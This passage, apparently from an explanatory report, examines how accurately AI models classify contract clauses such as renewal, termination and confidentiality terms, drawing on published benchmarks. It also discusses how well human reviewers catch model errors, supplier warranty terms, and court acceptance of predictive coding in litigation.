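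For clause classification, the most useful specification is a minimum recall on an agreed test set. The parties could assemble contracts with 200 renewal terms, some of them in schedules, and have lawyers mark the correct answers. The supplier shouldn't use these contracts to train or adjust the software. The warranty should promise a lower figure than the tool's usual recall. If the supplier promised 95%, a tool with a true recall of 95% would fail the test by chance about four times in ten. If the supplier promised 90%, that tool would almost always pass, while one whose recall had fallen to 80% would almost always fail.

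The agreement should also state what happens after a failure. A refund alone would leave the missed clauses in the customer's contracts. The supplier could instead pay for people to reread the affected contracts, who might find a renewal term before its notice window closes. A customer who wants to compare the software with rival tools should first check that the terms allow it. Spellbook bans using its platform for competitive purposes, including benchmarking against competing products.

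A test result is reliable only while the software stays the same. Venable (2026), a US law firm, advises customers to require advance notice when a provider plans to retire a model or make a significant change. Spellbook promises to make reasonable efforts to give prompt notice of changes that materially affect features named in the order, and not to make the platform materially worse. In 2024 it gave customers 30 days to end an order after a change that materially reduced the platform's features. But a new model could leave every feature in place and still miss different clauses than the old one did. A stronger term would require notice of any new model and a fresh run of the test set before the switch, and would let the customer leave if the model fails.

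The customer also needs access to the logs. A useful record would contain the text the model received, the labels it gave, and the model version and settings used. In England a customer usually has six years from a breach to sue in contract, far longer than 90 days. A customer worried about confidentiality can ask to export the logs and store them itself.

A higher cap for a few named categories would put more of the supplier's money at risk without making its liability unlimited. For example, the cap could be $1.2 million for missed renewal, termination and change-of-control clauses, and one year's fees for everything else. The parties should also agree that unwanted renewal fees count as a direct loss, so that the ban on claims for consequential losses does not exclude them despite the higher cap. The supplier will probably charge more for this. The customer should ask whether the supplier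 has the money or insurance to pay, because a small company with no insurance may be able to pay very little of a $1.2 million claim. *Contracts Covering Risk As Insurance Retreats from AI Exposure* (Mack, 2026) describes contracts covering some of the risks that insurance used to cover.

In return, the supplier will usually want to be excused from liability if the customer skips an agreed human check. That is fair if the agreement describes the check precisely. A duty to "review all output" is too vague, because if a clause was missed, the supplier would argue that the duty required rereading the entire contract.

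A small firm that signs up online may have no chance to negotiate any of this. A larger customer has the most bargaining power before it signs and when its subscription is up for renewal. Unless the order says otherwise, Spellbook's subscriptions renew automatically for 12 months if neither side gives notice at least 30 days before the term ends, so a customer that wants better terms needs to keep track of that deadline.

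## How often models put clauses in the wrong category

A benchmark score for contract software can combine several kinds of mistake, not all of which send a clause to the wrong reader. For example, the renewal sentence in Schedule 3 of the payroll contract requires 90 days' notice to stop the renewal. A model asked for the notice period could answer that the contract has no such clause, quote the words about renewal but leave out the 90 days, or quote the whole sentence but give the period as 30 days.

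A blank answer misroutes the clause because no reviewer sees it. If the model quotes too little or gives a wrong number, a reviewer still sees the sentence and can check the answer against the contract. An error rate of 20% could therefore mean that a fifth of the clauses never reach a lawyer, or that all of them do, some with incomplete quotations or wrong numbers.

### ContractEval and its strict rule

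*ContractEval*, published by Liu and colleagues in August 2025, tested 19 models on CUAD's 41 questions about each of 102 contracts. Those models are now old. GPT 4.1 mini had the best F1, 64.4%, compared with 64.1% for GPT 4.1. The best open model, which a firm could run on its own computers to keep client documents private, reached 54.0%.

These scores make the models look worse at routing than they were, because a partial quotation counts as a miss, just like a blank. But the researchers also reported how often each model wrongly answered "no related clause". Together with the F1 and F2 scores, those rates give a rough picture of what happened:

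| Model | Clause present: quoted in full | Clause present: other text or only part quoted | Clause present: wrongly left blank | Clause absent: text returned anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 69% | 24% | 7% | 20% |
| GPT 4.1 mini | 70% | 23% | 7% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 35% | 3% | 32% |

Apart from the blanks, these are estimates, and they assume that the published scores pool all the questions.

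GPT 4.1 failed on about 31% of the clauses. It returned nothing for 7%, and only part of the clause or the wrong text for the other 24%. A reviewer would usually notice the clause from a partial quotation, but might miss it if the model quoted the wrong part of the contract.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely left an answer blank when the contract had a related clause, partly because it flagged so much. It returned text for nearly half of the questions whose correct answer was "no related clause". Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, never wrongly left an answer blank, yet its F1 was only 18.8%. Giving every clause every label would also avoid wrong blanks.

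F1 can fall when a model misses fewer clauses. With reasoning mode on, Qwen3 14B wrongly left 12% of the clauses blank, down from 17%, and its quotations overlapped slightly more with the annotators' passages, but its F1 fell from 47% to 39%. A firm that worries mainly about missed clauses might still prefer to use reasoning mode.

Scores also varied greatly by category. *ContractEval* compared two models category by category, GPT 4.1 mini and Gemma 3 12B. Both scored close to zero on the notice period for stopping a renewal, although GPT 4.1 mini scored around 90% on governing law. The near-zero scores may not mean that the models missed the clauses. A model that answered "90 days" would score zero if the annotators had marked the whole sentence, and the category scores don't separate short quotations from blanks. *ContractEval* gives no score for general confidentiality duties, because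 CUAD has no category for them.

### Missed clauses and invented ones

Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026), in *LegalHalluLens*, counted missed clauses separately from invented ones. They ran four models three times on all 510 CUAD contracts and collected almost 250,000 answers. A model missed a clause if it called a category absent when the annotators had marked a clause, and invented one if it did the reverse. The F1 scores below follow from the other figures:

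| Model | Missed, as a share of clauses present | Invented, as a share of categories absent | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% | 19.1% | 85.6% | 81% |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.8% | 13.4% | 87.5% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6% | 11.8% | 88.3% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.0% | 7.7% | 89.0% | 83% |

A buyer who chose by accuracy would pick Llama, even though it missed four times as many clauses as Gemini. Gemini would also rank last by F1. An average contract had clauses in about 13 of the 41 categories, so Llama missed two or three clauses per contract, while Gemini missed about three clauses in every five contracts. Gemini also reported about five clauses per contract that weren't there, compared with two for Llama.

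An average across categories can also hide a serious weakness. Llama missed 53% of the clauses whose main content is a number, a group that includes liability caps.

Even these figures may understate how often the models missed a clause. If a model returned the wrong passage for a category that was present, it still counted as having found the category. The mistake showed up only when the researchers checked the content of the answers.

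Another AI model marked 51% to 57% of the answers for detected clauses as wrong. It was instructed to fail any answer that dropped an exception, changed "may" to "must", or got any number wrong. No lawyer checked its verdicts, so these rates are less reliable than the counts of missed clauses.

The judge found far fewer errors in dates and time periods (29% to 35%) than in amounts and obligations (65% to 74%). Part of the reason is that a notice period is often a single number, while an obligation may have several conditions and exceptions. Most of these content errors would not misroute a clause, but they could mislead someone who reads the model's answer instead of the clause.

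### Termination and confidentiality clauses

Lincoln and colleagues at Onit tested newer models on their 26 items in 2026, using 24 contracts from US securities filings. At least two lawyers reviewed every contract, and a senior lawyer settled their disagreements. This review produced 508 labelled answers. The five general models had overall F1 scores between 77.9% and 82.0%, and Onit's own model, Olava Extract, scored 84.2%.

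| F1 (%) | Olava Extract | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | 88.7 | 73.9 | 79.6 | 77.1 | 79.5 | 75.5 |
| Termination notice window | 75.0 | 76.5 | 71.0 | 60.6 | 68.8 | 61.1 |
| Consequences of termination | 78.7 | 66.0 | 72.2 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 60.2 |
| Confidentiality | 80.0 | 78.2 | 84.4 | 81.8 | 74.2 | 72.0 |
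| Renewal term | 57.1 | 66.7 | 61.5 | 57.1 | 66.7 | 57.1 |
| Renewal notice period | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75.0 | 100 |
| All 26 items | 84.2 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 79.6 | 82.0 | 78.3 |

Onit's scoring was looser than *ContractEval*'s. For termination and confidentiality clauses, a quotation counted as correct if it overlapped with the passage the lawyers had marked. For notice periods, an answer passed if either the stated period or the quotation matched, so a model could pass by quoting the right sentence even if it gave the wrong number of days. The scores are therefore a better guide to whether a model finds a clause than to whether it reads the clause correctly.

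Five of the six systems scored 100% on the renewal notice period, the item on which *ContractEval*'s two models scored close to zero. Newer models and easier scoring probably both helped. But the sample was tiny. The item appeared in about a quarter of Onit's development documents, and at that rate 24 contracts would contain six notice periods. A tool that finds 80% of notice periods would find all six about a quarter of the time. A firm can't work out from either result how many notice periods a model would miss in 400 contracts.

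GPT-5.4 found the largest share of the labelled items, 90.2% compared with 87.4% for Olava Extract. It still came last on overall F1 because it also gave many unsupported answers, which lowered its precision. A law firm whose reviewers check every flag might reasonably choose GPT-5.4, while a company that puts the results straight into a database would probably prefer Olava Extract.

Onit had an interest in the result because Olava Extract is its own model. The company trained it on almost 90,000 examples in the same format as the test, which gave it an advantage over the general models, which got instructions but no worked examples. Each model processed each contract only once, and the researchers calculated no confidence intervals, so Olava Extract's lead of 2.2 percentage points over the best general model could be due to chance.

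The choice of contracts may have raised everyone's scores. Onit chose them from a pool in which a preliminary software pass had found at least 22 of the 26 items. This excluded contracts with few of the items, but also contracts in which the software had trouble finding them, which are the ones a firm most needs to know about.

Specialised training does not always produce the best model. In *Thomson*, the large legal publisher Thomson Reuters scored its own specially trained model at 71.0% for "contract understanding", below GPT-5.4 at 74.9% and Kimi K3, an open model, at 77.2%. These results are a reason not to generalise from Onit's result, although they don't measure how often models miss clauses.

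### Reading confidentiality agreements

A confidentiality clause is often easier to find than to understand, particularly in a confidentiality agreement, where most of the text is about secrecy. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models understood such agreements. They used ContractNLI, a public dataset that pairs each agreement with the same 17 statements, one of which is that some duties continue after the agreement ends. The model has to decide whether the agreement supports, contradicts or does not mention each statement.

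The test covered 123 agreements and 2,091 answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy at 83.2%, followed by GPT-5.6 Terra (82.6%), Gemini 3.5 Flash (82.5%), Claude Sonnet 5 (82.4%) and GPT-6 Astra (81.8%). These differences are too small to rank the models. GPT-6 Astra cost about 9 cents per agreement, nearly 70 times as much as Gemini 3.5 Flash, and was no more accurate.

The models made different mistakes, however. Sonnet 5 correctly identified 90% of the supported statements but only 55% of the contradicted ones. Astra identified 94% of the supported statements and 75% of the contradicted ones, but it did worse on statements that the agreement did not mention, identifying 71% of them compared with Sonnet's 80%.

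Suppose a company sends a confidentiality agreement to a lawyer only if the model reports that it contradicts company policy. Sonnet's overall accuracy of 82% would be a poor measure of how well this rule works, because the rule depends on catching contradictions, and Sonnet missed 45% of them. The model might miss more or fewer contradictions of the company's own policy than of these 17 statements.

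Some of the apparent errors may be disagreements with the people who labelled the data. In *Breaking Bureaucracy*, Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026) retrained a much older and smaller model on ContractNLI's training examples. It reached 86.9% on the same 123 agreements, higher than any of the newer models in either study. A likely reason is that it learned how these annotators distinguish "contradicts" from "does not mention". A law firm's lawyers may distinguish them differently.

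Baratov and colleagues also tested ten open models that a government inspectorate or law firm could run privately. The best, Gemma 4 26B, reached 81.2%. They then checked whether the models gave higher probabilities to their correct labels than to their wrong ones. Only two of the smaller Gemma models did so reliably for all three labels, and Gemma 4 26B did not do so reliably for any. Sending only Gemma 4 26B's low-confidence answers to a lawyer could therefore let many errors through.

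### When the wording of the request changes the answer

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model would give the same answer when only the request changed. They chose one statement for each of 30 agreements. In some requests, the model saw only that statement. In others, it saw all 17 statements but had to label only the chosen one. In the rest, it had to label all 17, with the chosen statement either first or last. The researchers sent each version three times, so every comparison between two versions covered 90 pairs of answers.

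Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 14 of its 90 answers when the chosen statement moved from first to last, even though the agreement, the statement and the correct label stayed the same. Twelve of those 14 answers went from right to wrong. Astra changed fewer answers, three or four in each comparison.

A model's overall accuracy can hide changes in its individual answers. When GPT-5.6 Terra had to label all 17 statements instead of one, it still got 75 out of 90 right, but seven of its answers changed, across five agreements. Three went from wrong to right, three from right to wrong, and one from one wrong label to another.

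Some of this is randomness, since a model can answer the same request differently on different days. To separate randomness from the effect of varying the request, the researchers sent four of the systems the same request 12 times and compared the results with those from 12 varied requests. Sonnet 5 gave the same answer all 12 times on 29 of the 30 statements when the request stayed the same, but on only 23 when it varied.

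A firm should test the exact request it plans to use. A model's accuracy when asked only about termination clauses is weak evidence of its accuracy when asked for 26 items at once.

### Twelve identical answers can all be wrong

A firm might hope to catch errors by asking the same question several times and trusting the answer if it never changes. In the same study, the researchers asked each system 12 times about one statement in each of the 93 remaining agreements, then looked at the cases in which all 12 answers agreed.

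Sonnet 5's unanimous answers were wrong in 6 of 76 cases (8%), Terra's in 8 of 72 (11%) and Gemini 3.5 Flash's in 11 of 77 (14%). Jev is a cheaper system that picks from fixed choices, and the researchers treat it separately from language models. Of these four systems, it gave unanimous answers most often, and those answers had the highest error rate, 17 of 84 (20%). Astra took part only in the smaller test on 30 agreements, where 6 of its 28 unanimous answers were wrong (21%).

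Repeating a question helps when errors are random. Sonnet answered about 15% of these questions wrongly. If its errors were independent, the chance of 12 wrong answers in a row would be less than one in a billion. This happened for six of the 93 statements, which produced 42% of all Sonnet's wrong or invalid answers. The errors were not independent because a model that misreads an exception once will probably misread it the same way the next time.

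For the same reason, voting helped very little. When the researchers arranged the request in three different ways and took the majority answer, accuracy on the 93 agreements changed by about one percentage point at most, and it fell for three of the four systems. Asking three times also costs about three times as much.

Disagreement between the answers is more useful than agreement, because it shows that at least one of them is wrong. A firm can send clauses with conflicting answers to a lawyer, but it shouldn't treat unanimous answers as checked.

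### Using a model as the final check

A model can also check a contract for mistakes before it is signed, as a junior lawyer might. For *ContractScrub* (2026), experienced lawyers wrote contracts containing errors such as misused defined terms, wrong cross-references and inconsistent wording. Only one of the leading models found more than 60% of the errors, averaged across error types.

This is proofreading, not clause classification, but some of the errors are similar to ones that cause loss. In the earlier example, clause 20 listed the clauses that survive termination and left out the confidentiality duty in clause 9. A reader must compare two distant parts of the contract to notice that omission, just as they must to catch a wrong cross-reference. A firm that relied on a model for this last check should expect it to miss many such problems.

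Yadav and Gurugubelli tried a more elaborate check. They had a model extract the clauses from 120 contracts, then used copies of the same model to review the results. One copy challenged each answer, another defended it with quotations, and others searched the contract again and made the final decision. Invented clauses fell from 524 to 287, but the share of missed clauses fell only from 15.8% to 14.4%, and the number of clauses with wrong content went from 642 to 641.

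The extra checking was therefore best at removing wrong flags, which a human reviewer would see anyway. The researchers had designed it to add a clause only after both agreement in the debate and confirmation from a separate search. A system with a looser rule might recover more missed clauses, but would probably also invent more clauses.

### Models and contracts that the tests leave out

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 were included in the tests on confidentiality agreements, but not in *ContractEval*, *LegalHalluLens* or Onit's study, so those three studies don't show how many termination or renewal clauses either model would miss. They might well miss fewer than the older models did. But Astra's result on confidentiality agreements is a reason not to assume that the newest or most expensive model is the most accurate.

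The contracts also differ from much of what a company keeps in its files. CUAD and Onit both used contracts from US securities filings. These are companies' more important agreements, usually filed as clean text and often negotiated by lawyers. A company's own archive may include poor scans, order forms and several amendments to the same agreement. Lincoln and colleagues list amendments, order forms and schedules among the documents that still need testing, and the payroll client's renewal term was in a schedule.

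CUAD and its answers have been online since 2021, so a model may also have seen them during training, which would make its score higher than it would be on private contracts. But a company that has signed the same template 400 times might get better results than the benchmarks suggest, because a model that reads the template correctly once will probably do so again. A company can't tell from the public scores which effect would be larger for its own contracts.

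The tests also have a separate question for each category, so the same sentence can be a correct answer to both the fees question and the renewal question. A system that allows only one label per clause could still misroute the sentence in Schedule 3, and that error would not affect any of these benchmark scores.

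## How often human reviewers catch the model's errors

A wrong label does no harm if the reviewer spots it in time. But people overlook clauses too, so a useful baseline is how much lawyers find in a contract without software.

### What lawyers find without software

*Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison in which junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers checked ten real procurement contracts against the client's standards. For each standard, the reviewers decided whether the contract met it and pointed to the passage that settled the question. The answer key was the majority view of a group of senior lawyers.

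| | Problems found (recall) | Reported problems that were real (precision) | Right passage located (recall) | Average time per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers | 84.5% | 87.6% | 54.2% | 56 minutes |
| Outsourced reviewers | 82.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 201 minutes |

Both groups missed about one problem in six, and they did much worse at locating the relevant passage. Part of that gap may come from reviewers who chose a different but sensible passage, since several clauses can affect the same term. But the lower figures still matter here, because clause classification is more like locating a passage than like judging whether a contract meets a client's standard.

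Martin and colleagues work for Onit, and their comparison used a small sample of ten contracts. Onit's 2026 study, by Lincoln and colleagues, cites the comparison as evidence that models matched or exceeded human accuracy. That fairly describes how well the best model spotted problems, but the outsourced reviewers had a higher F1 than all six models at locating the relevant passage.

The senior lawyers often disagreed with one another. They scored 0.72 on a consistency scale where 1 means identical answers, and the junior lawyers scored 0.77. Some of the juniors' supposed mistakes may therefore match what one of the senior lawyers thought. The outsourced reviewers scored 1 but missed 18% of the problems. Because they all gave the same answers, a second outsourced reviewer would not have caught anything the first one missed.

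Lawyers also disagree about the quality of a model's work. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), two expert attorneys rated 100 AI-written summaries of complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. Both thought 58 of the summaries were ready to publish, but they disagreed about another 33, although each summary was only one sentence long.

### Law students checking an AI's recommendations

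*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes two measures of how well people use an AI tool: how often they accept its correct answers and how often they catch its wrong ones. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, argues that research on legal AI has measured how often the tools fail but not how likely a lawyer is to notice.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment that measures this for one kind of legal review. It studied court orders that a claimant wins because the defendant never responded. Companies that buy unpaid debts request thousands of these orders in Los Angeles each year. Court staff have about four minutes to check each file against more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers re-examined 92 requests and found six with a defect that should have prevented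 any judgment, such as a claim brought too late. The court had not rejected any of the six.

The researchers then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 files to check. The files averaged about 55 pages, and the students had up to ten minutes for each. One group worked without AI. The other group saw a recommendation on each requirement from an assistant running on GPT-4.1, with supporting quotations from the file.

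Students with the assistant were right about 94% of the time, compared with 88% for students without it. They also spent about 37 seconds on each requirement instead of 49. The gains were less even for the defects themselves:

| Requirement | Defects | Found without AI | Found with AI | Rejections that were right, without AI | Rejections that were right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim in time | 32 | 91% | 97% | 41% | 57% |
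| Debtor's address | 19 | 68% | 63% | 34% | 57% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 61% | 94% | 46% | 49% |
| Balance of the debt | 14 | 79% | 86% | 30% | 57% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 50% | 50% | 12% | 21% |

In total, students without AI found 67 of the 89 defects (75%), and students with AI found 75 (84%). Six of the eight extra defects came from a single requirement, and more than one student sometimes reviewed the same file, so the improvement could easily be smaller or larger in another sample. Wrong rejections fell more consistently across the requirements.

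The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time. Adding a student raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. Worledge and colleagues found that students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but they must also have replaced some of its correct answers with wrong ones, or the improvement would have been larger. Students also showed some automation bias. For most requirements, they accepted a few wrong recommendations on files that students without AI had judged correctly.

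Contract reviewers might do better or worse than these students, who were new to the work. More importantly, the students had to answer every question, including those where the assistant had found no problem. A lawyer working through a queue of flagged clauses isn't prompted to consider the unflagged ones.

The assistant also flagged a requirement for a person to check when it couldn't find evidence for it, such as proof of the debtor's address. Contract software could likewise flag missing terms that almost every contract needs, such as an end date. Flagging missing optional terms would work badly, because the average contract in CUAD has no clause in about 28 of the 41 categories, and a reviewer who received 28 warnings per contract would soon stop reading them.

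### Experiments on legal writing and reading

Most of the other experiments with law students tested how well they write with AI. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), the first randomised trial, found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two later tools: OpenAI's o1-preview and Vincent AI, which bases its answers on legal sources. Each of the 127 students in the trial did two tasks without AI and two with each tool, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan Law School's magazine. Both tools improved the overall quality of the work on four of the six tasks. Neither improved the results on the only contract task, drafting a non-disclosure agreement.

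LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that the students' work contained 11 hallucinations (invented facts or sources) when they used o1-preview and three when they used Vincent AI. If every student finished every task, they completed about 250 assignments with each tool. These counts include only the errors that students left in their work, so we can't calculate what share they caught without knowing how many they removed.

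Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a trial in which about 100 law students used AI to revise a legal memo. Weaker drafts often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* suggests fatigue, time pressure and too much deference to the AI as possible reasons. In contract review, a lawyer could likewise abandon a correct reading of a clause because the software classified it differently.

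The results for reading are more encouraging. Nielsen and colleagues asked 206 law students questions about three complaints. Students who saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced an AI model's summary finished about 30% faster than students without AI, with no measured loss of quality. In a related study, highlighting did not change how students divided their time among the parts of a document. That is good news for a lawyer who reads the whole contract and uses the labels as an index.

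The researchers chose only complaints whose summaries both attorneys had approved, so we can learn little from the experiment about what happens when the AI is wrong. Two of the four researchers work for Thomson Reuters, which supplied the tool.

### When the suggested label is wrong

The experiment most like checking a clause's label is about reporting illegal social media posts. EU law lets users report these posts, and some platforms require them to choose a legal category. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany, recruited online, to report illegal posts and choose the category from a list of provisions in German law. Each person saw 12 posts, two of which were illegal. An AI advised 300 of the participants, and its advice was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

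Half of those 300 saw one suggested provision, already highlighted, with a short reason. The other half saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. When the AI was wrong, its arguments favoured the wrong provision.

| What the AI showed | Chose the right provision when the AI was right | Chose the right provision when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
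| Arguments for and against several provisions | 82.0% | 74.0% |

When the AI gave a single suggestion and it was wrong, more than half of the participants chose the wrong provision. The arguments helped many people avoid this, but raised the median decision time from 204 to 236 seconds.

The type of error also mattered. People were most likely to make a mistake when the AI suggested a closely related provision, such as the one on incitement to crime for a post that was hate speech. They did better when its suggestion had nothing to do with the post. Contract reviewers probably have the same difficulty. A reviewer would probably question the label "governing law" on a clause about invoices, but "assignment" looks right on a clause that also covers a change of control.

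This evidence applies only indirectly to lawyers, because the participants were ordinary internet users who earned at most £3.60. Lawyers know the categories better and have more to lose. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives a reason to expect lawyers to do better. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing something close to their real job found much weaker evidence of bias or none.

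The 46% figure is therefore probably too low for a lawyer carefully checking an important contract. It may be closer for someone who confirms hundreds of labels a day and never learns which were wrong.

### What makes errors easier or harder to catch

Errors may be harder to catch when they are rare. In the Los Angeles experiment, students found at least 91% of the defects in the most common category but only half of those in the rarest, which had six defects in 204 reviews. Rarity may not be the whole explanation, because the rarest category also took more reasoning: students had to check who had owned the debt. But a reviewer who has just confirmed 200 correct labels has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong, and these runs of correct labels will get longer as models improve.

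Time probably matters too, although the experiment did not compare different time limits. The students working without AI correctly rejected eight of the 11 files with the most serious defects, while the court had caught none of the six in its own sample. The students had ten minutes for each file and the court had four. The students also had a checklist and fresh training, so time alone can't explain the difference. Still, an organisation that uses AI to cut review time from ten minutes to four shouldn't expect its reviewers to do as well as these students.

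According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), reviewers also rely less on wrong advice if they make their own decision before seeing it. For contracts, this would mean hiding the AI's label until the reviewer has read the clause and chosen a category, which takes longer.

According to the same summary, explanations can increase over-reliance on the AI, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Worledge and colleagues similarly distinguish explanations of the AI's reasoning from explanations that point to evidence. For the sentence in Schedule 3, the explanation "this clause concerns payment because it sets a monthly fee" is true and persuasive, but it draws attention away from the renewal. A link to the full sentence gives the reviewer a chance to notice the renewal.

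In the Los Angeles experiment, quotations saved the most time on requirements that made students search several pages for a particular fact. Quotations can't help when the AI leaves an answer blank. As Williams points out, the only way to find something an AI left out is to redo its work.

Warnings alone don't seem to be enough to make reviewers catch errors. Goodman reports in the Law Gazette that a judge criticised the law firm Pinsent Masons in 2026 after a junior associate submitted inaccurate material from an AI tool. The tool had repeatedly reminded the associate to check its citations. When the judge questioned one, the associate replied with an AI-generated explanation, which was also inaccurate. The lawyers in charge of the case did not know the associate had used AI.

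A judge or an opponent will often find a mistake like that within weeks. But Alex Smith of iManage, a legal software company, told Goodman that nobody discovers an AI's mistake in a contract until something goes wrong. Contract reviewers therefore get little feedback on their misses and could repeat the same mistake for years, whereas the court staff in Los Angeles hear from judges about their work.

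### What a reviewer's signature can prevent

None of these experiments tests clause routing directly. In both experiments on checking an AI's advice, people had the file or post they were judging in front of them. To test routing, researchers would have to give lawyers a queue of flagged clauses from contracts in which the model had missed some, let them open the full text, and count how often they found the clauses the model missed.

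The evidence supports holding reviewers responsible for errors in flagged clauses if they have the source text and enough time. Law students with ten minutes per file corrected most of the mistakes in the clauses they reviewed, and a qualified lawyer should do at least as well. A lawyer has little excuse for confirming the label "termination for convenience" when the clause allows termination only for a material breach.

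A reviewer has a better excuse if the organisation designed the review in a way that makes mistakes likely. Suppose it shows one highlighted label, allows 30 seconds per clause and never tells reviewers what they missed. Even conscientious reviewers will miss some wrong labels that are closely related to the right ones. If the organisation then blames whoever clicked "confirm", it is using that person as the crumple zone Elish described.

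In the invented set of 1,000 clauses, the model wrongly flagged 20. If reviewers caught wrong flags as often as the people who saw a single suggestion, they would correct about nine. If they caught them as often as the people who saw arguments for several options, they would correct about 15. Neither rate would help with the ten termination clauses that the model missed, where the signature determines whom the client will blame but does almost nothing to prevent the loss.

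In the payroll example, the label "payment" was correct, but the finance employee had to notice that a second label was missing. That is harder than judging whether an AI's answer is right, which is what the experiments asked people to do. Someone who knows only about payments would probably catch missing labels less often than the students and internet users caught wrong answers.

With the 84.5% recall of Onit's junior lawyers, a lawyer who read all 1,000 clauses would find eight or nine of the ten, or fewer if the clauses that confuse a model also tend to confuse people. A missed clause therefore doesn't prove that the lawyer failed to read the contract.

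## Which clauses to read in full, which to sample, and what to record

Lawyers who read every clause still miss some, so an organisation could instead have them read the flagged clauses and a random sample of the rest. They would use the sample to estimate how many clauses had been missed, and end the review if the estimate was low enough. The best support for this approach is that judges have accepted something similar in lawsuits since 2012.

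### What judges accept in lawsuits

Each side in a lawsuit must usually search its own files and give the other side the relevant documents. A large company can have millions of emails, too many for lawyers to read. In predictive coding, also called technology-assisted review (TAR), a lawyer labels some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from those labels to score the rest.

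*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (Peck, 2012) appears to be the first court approval of this method. Five women were suing the advertising group Publicis and its subsidiary MSL for sex discrimination, and MSL had about three million emails to search. Its lawyers would train the software over seven rounds, reading at least 500 documents in each. They would then read a random sample of 2,399 documents the software had marked irrelevant. The women's lawyers would see everything in these samples except privileged documents.

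MSL wanted to review only the 40,000 highest-scoring documents, which at $5 each would cost $200,000. Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, refused to set a cut-off before anyone had seen the results. The women wanted to know in advance how many relevant documents the final sample could contain, and he thought that was premature too. He wrote that one "hot" document in the sample might be a reason to retrain the software, while several that added nothing to the case might not matter.

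Three years later, in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al*, Peck (2015) called it "black letter law" that courts will let a party use this software on its own documents. He added that courts should not hold the software to a higher standard than keyword searches or human reading.

England followed when Matthews (2016), in *Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd*, approved predictive coding for about 3.1 million documents in a dispute worth tens of millions of pounds. Estimates for the software ranged from about £182,000 to £469,000 plus monthly hosting, compared with several million pounds for people to read everything. Matthews expected the software to apply one senior lawyer's judgement more consistently than dozens of junior reviewers would. Both sides had agreed to the method, but according to Mondaq's *Acceptance of predictive coding in the UK continues to grow*, the High Court approved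 predictive coding a few months later against one party's wishes.

Under Rule 502(b) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that accidentally hands over a privileged document still has the right to keep it secret if it took reasonable steps to prevent the mistake and acted promptly to correct it. According to the explanatory note reproduced in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article V. Privileges* (2023), screening documents with advanced analytical software may count as reasonable steps. The party doesn't have to recheck everything it has sent, but it must follow up any obvious sign of an error.

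The same reasoning could apply to contracts. An invented archive of 400 contracts contains 60,000 clauses, of which 1,200 concern termination. The model flags 1,300 clauses as termination clauses and is right about 1,140 of them, so its recall is 95%. The other 60 termination clauses are among the 58,700 unflagged ones. A reviewer costs $120 an hour and takes three minutes a clause, so each clause costs $6 to review.

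Junior lawyers found 84.5% of the problems in Onit's 2024 study. If junior lawyers read all 60,000 clauses without software and found the same share of the termination clauses, they would find 1,014, which is 126 fewer than the model. Their review would cost $360,000, while reading only the flagged clauses would cost $7,800.

### Why a contract review is different

A party to a lawsuit has to make a reasonable search. Peck wrote that no lawyer could honestly certify a search of three million emails as "complete", and that the rules didn't require this. If the search misses one email, others may show the same facts. But a contract usually has only one renewal term, and missing it can cause the entire loss. The payroll client's loss would be the same even if its lawyers had found 95% of the renewal terms in its other contracts.

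A party to a lawsuit also has an opponent who wants to find its mistakes. The women's lawyers could object to MSL's labels, and Peck pointed out that an opponent can look for gaps in the documents it receives. A contract review has no such opponent. The payroll contractor knew about the renewal term, and it earned another $1.2 million because the client didn't.

Rule 502(b) helps even less, because it applies to mistakes that a party can correct. An opponent can return a privileged document, but a contractor doesn't have to accept a late notice. The duty to follow up on obvious signs of a mistake is a better guide. For example, if a set of termination clauses has no end date, as in the payroll contract, that is a sign that something is missing.

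The comparison with junior lawyers is also incomplete, because an organisation can use the model and still have people read the unflagged clauses. If those readers found 84.5% of the 60 clauses the model missed, the total found would rise from 1,140 to about 1,191. The comparison is a good reason to use the software, but it doesn't show that the organisation should leave the unflagged clauses unread.

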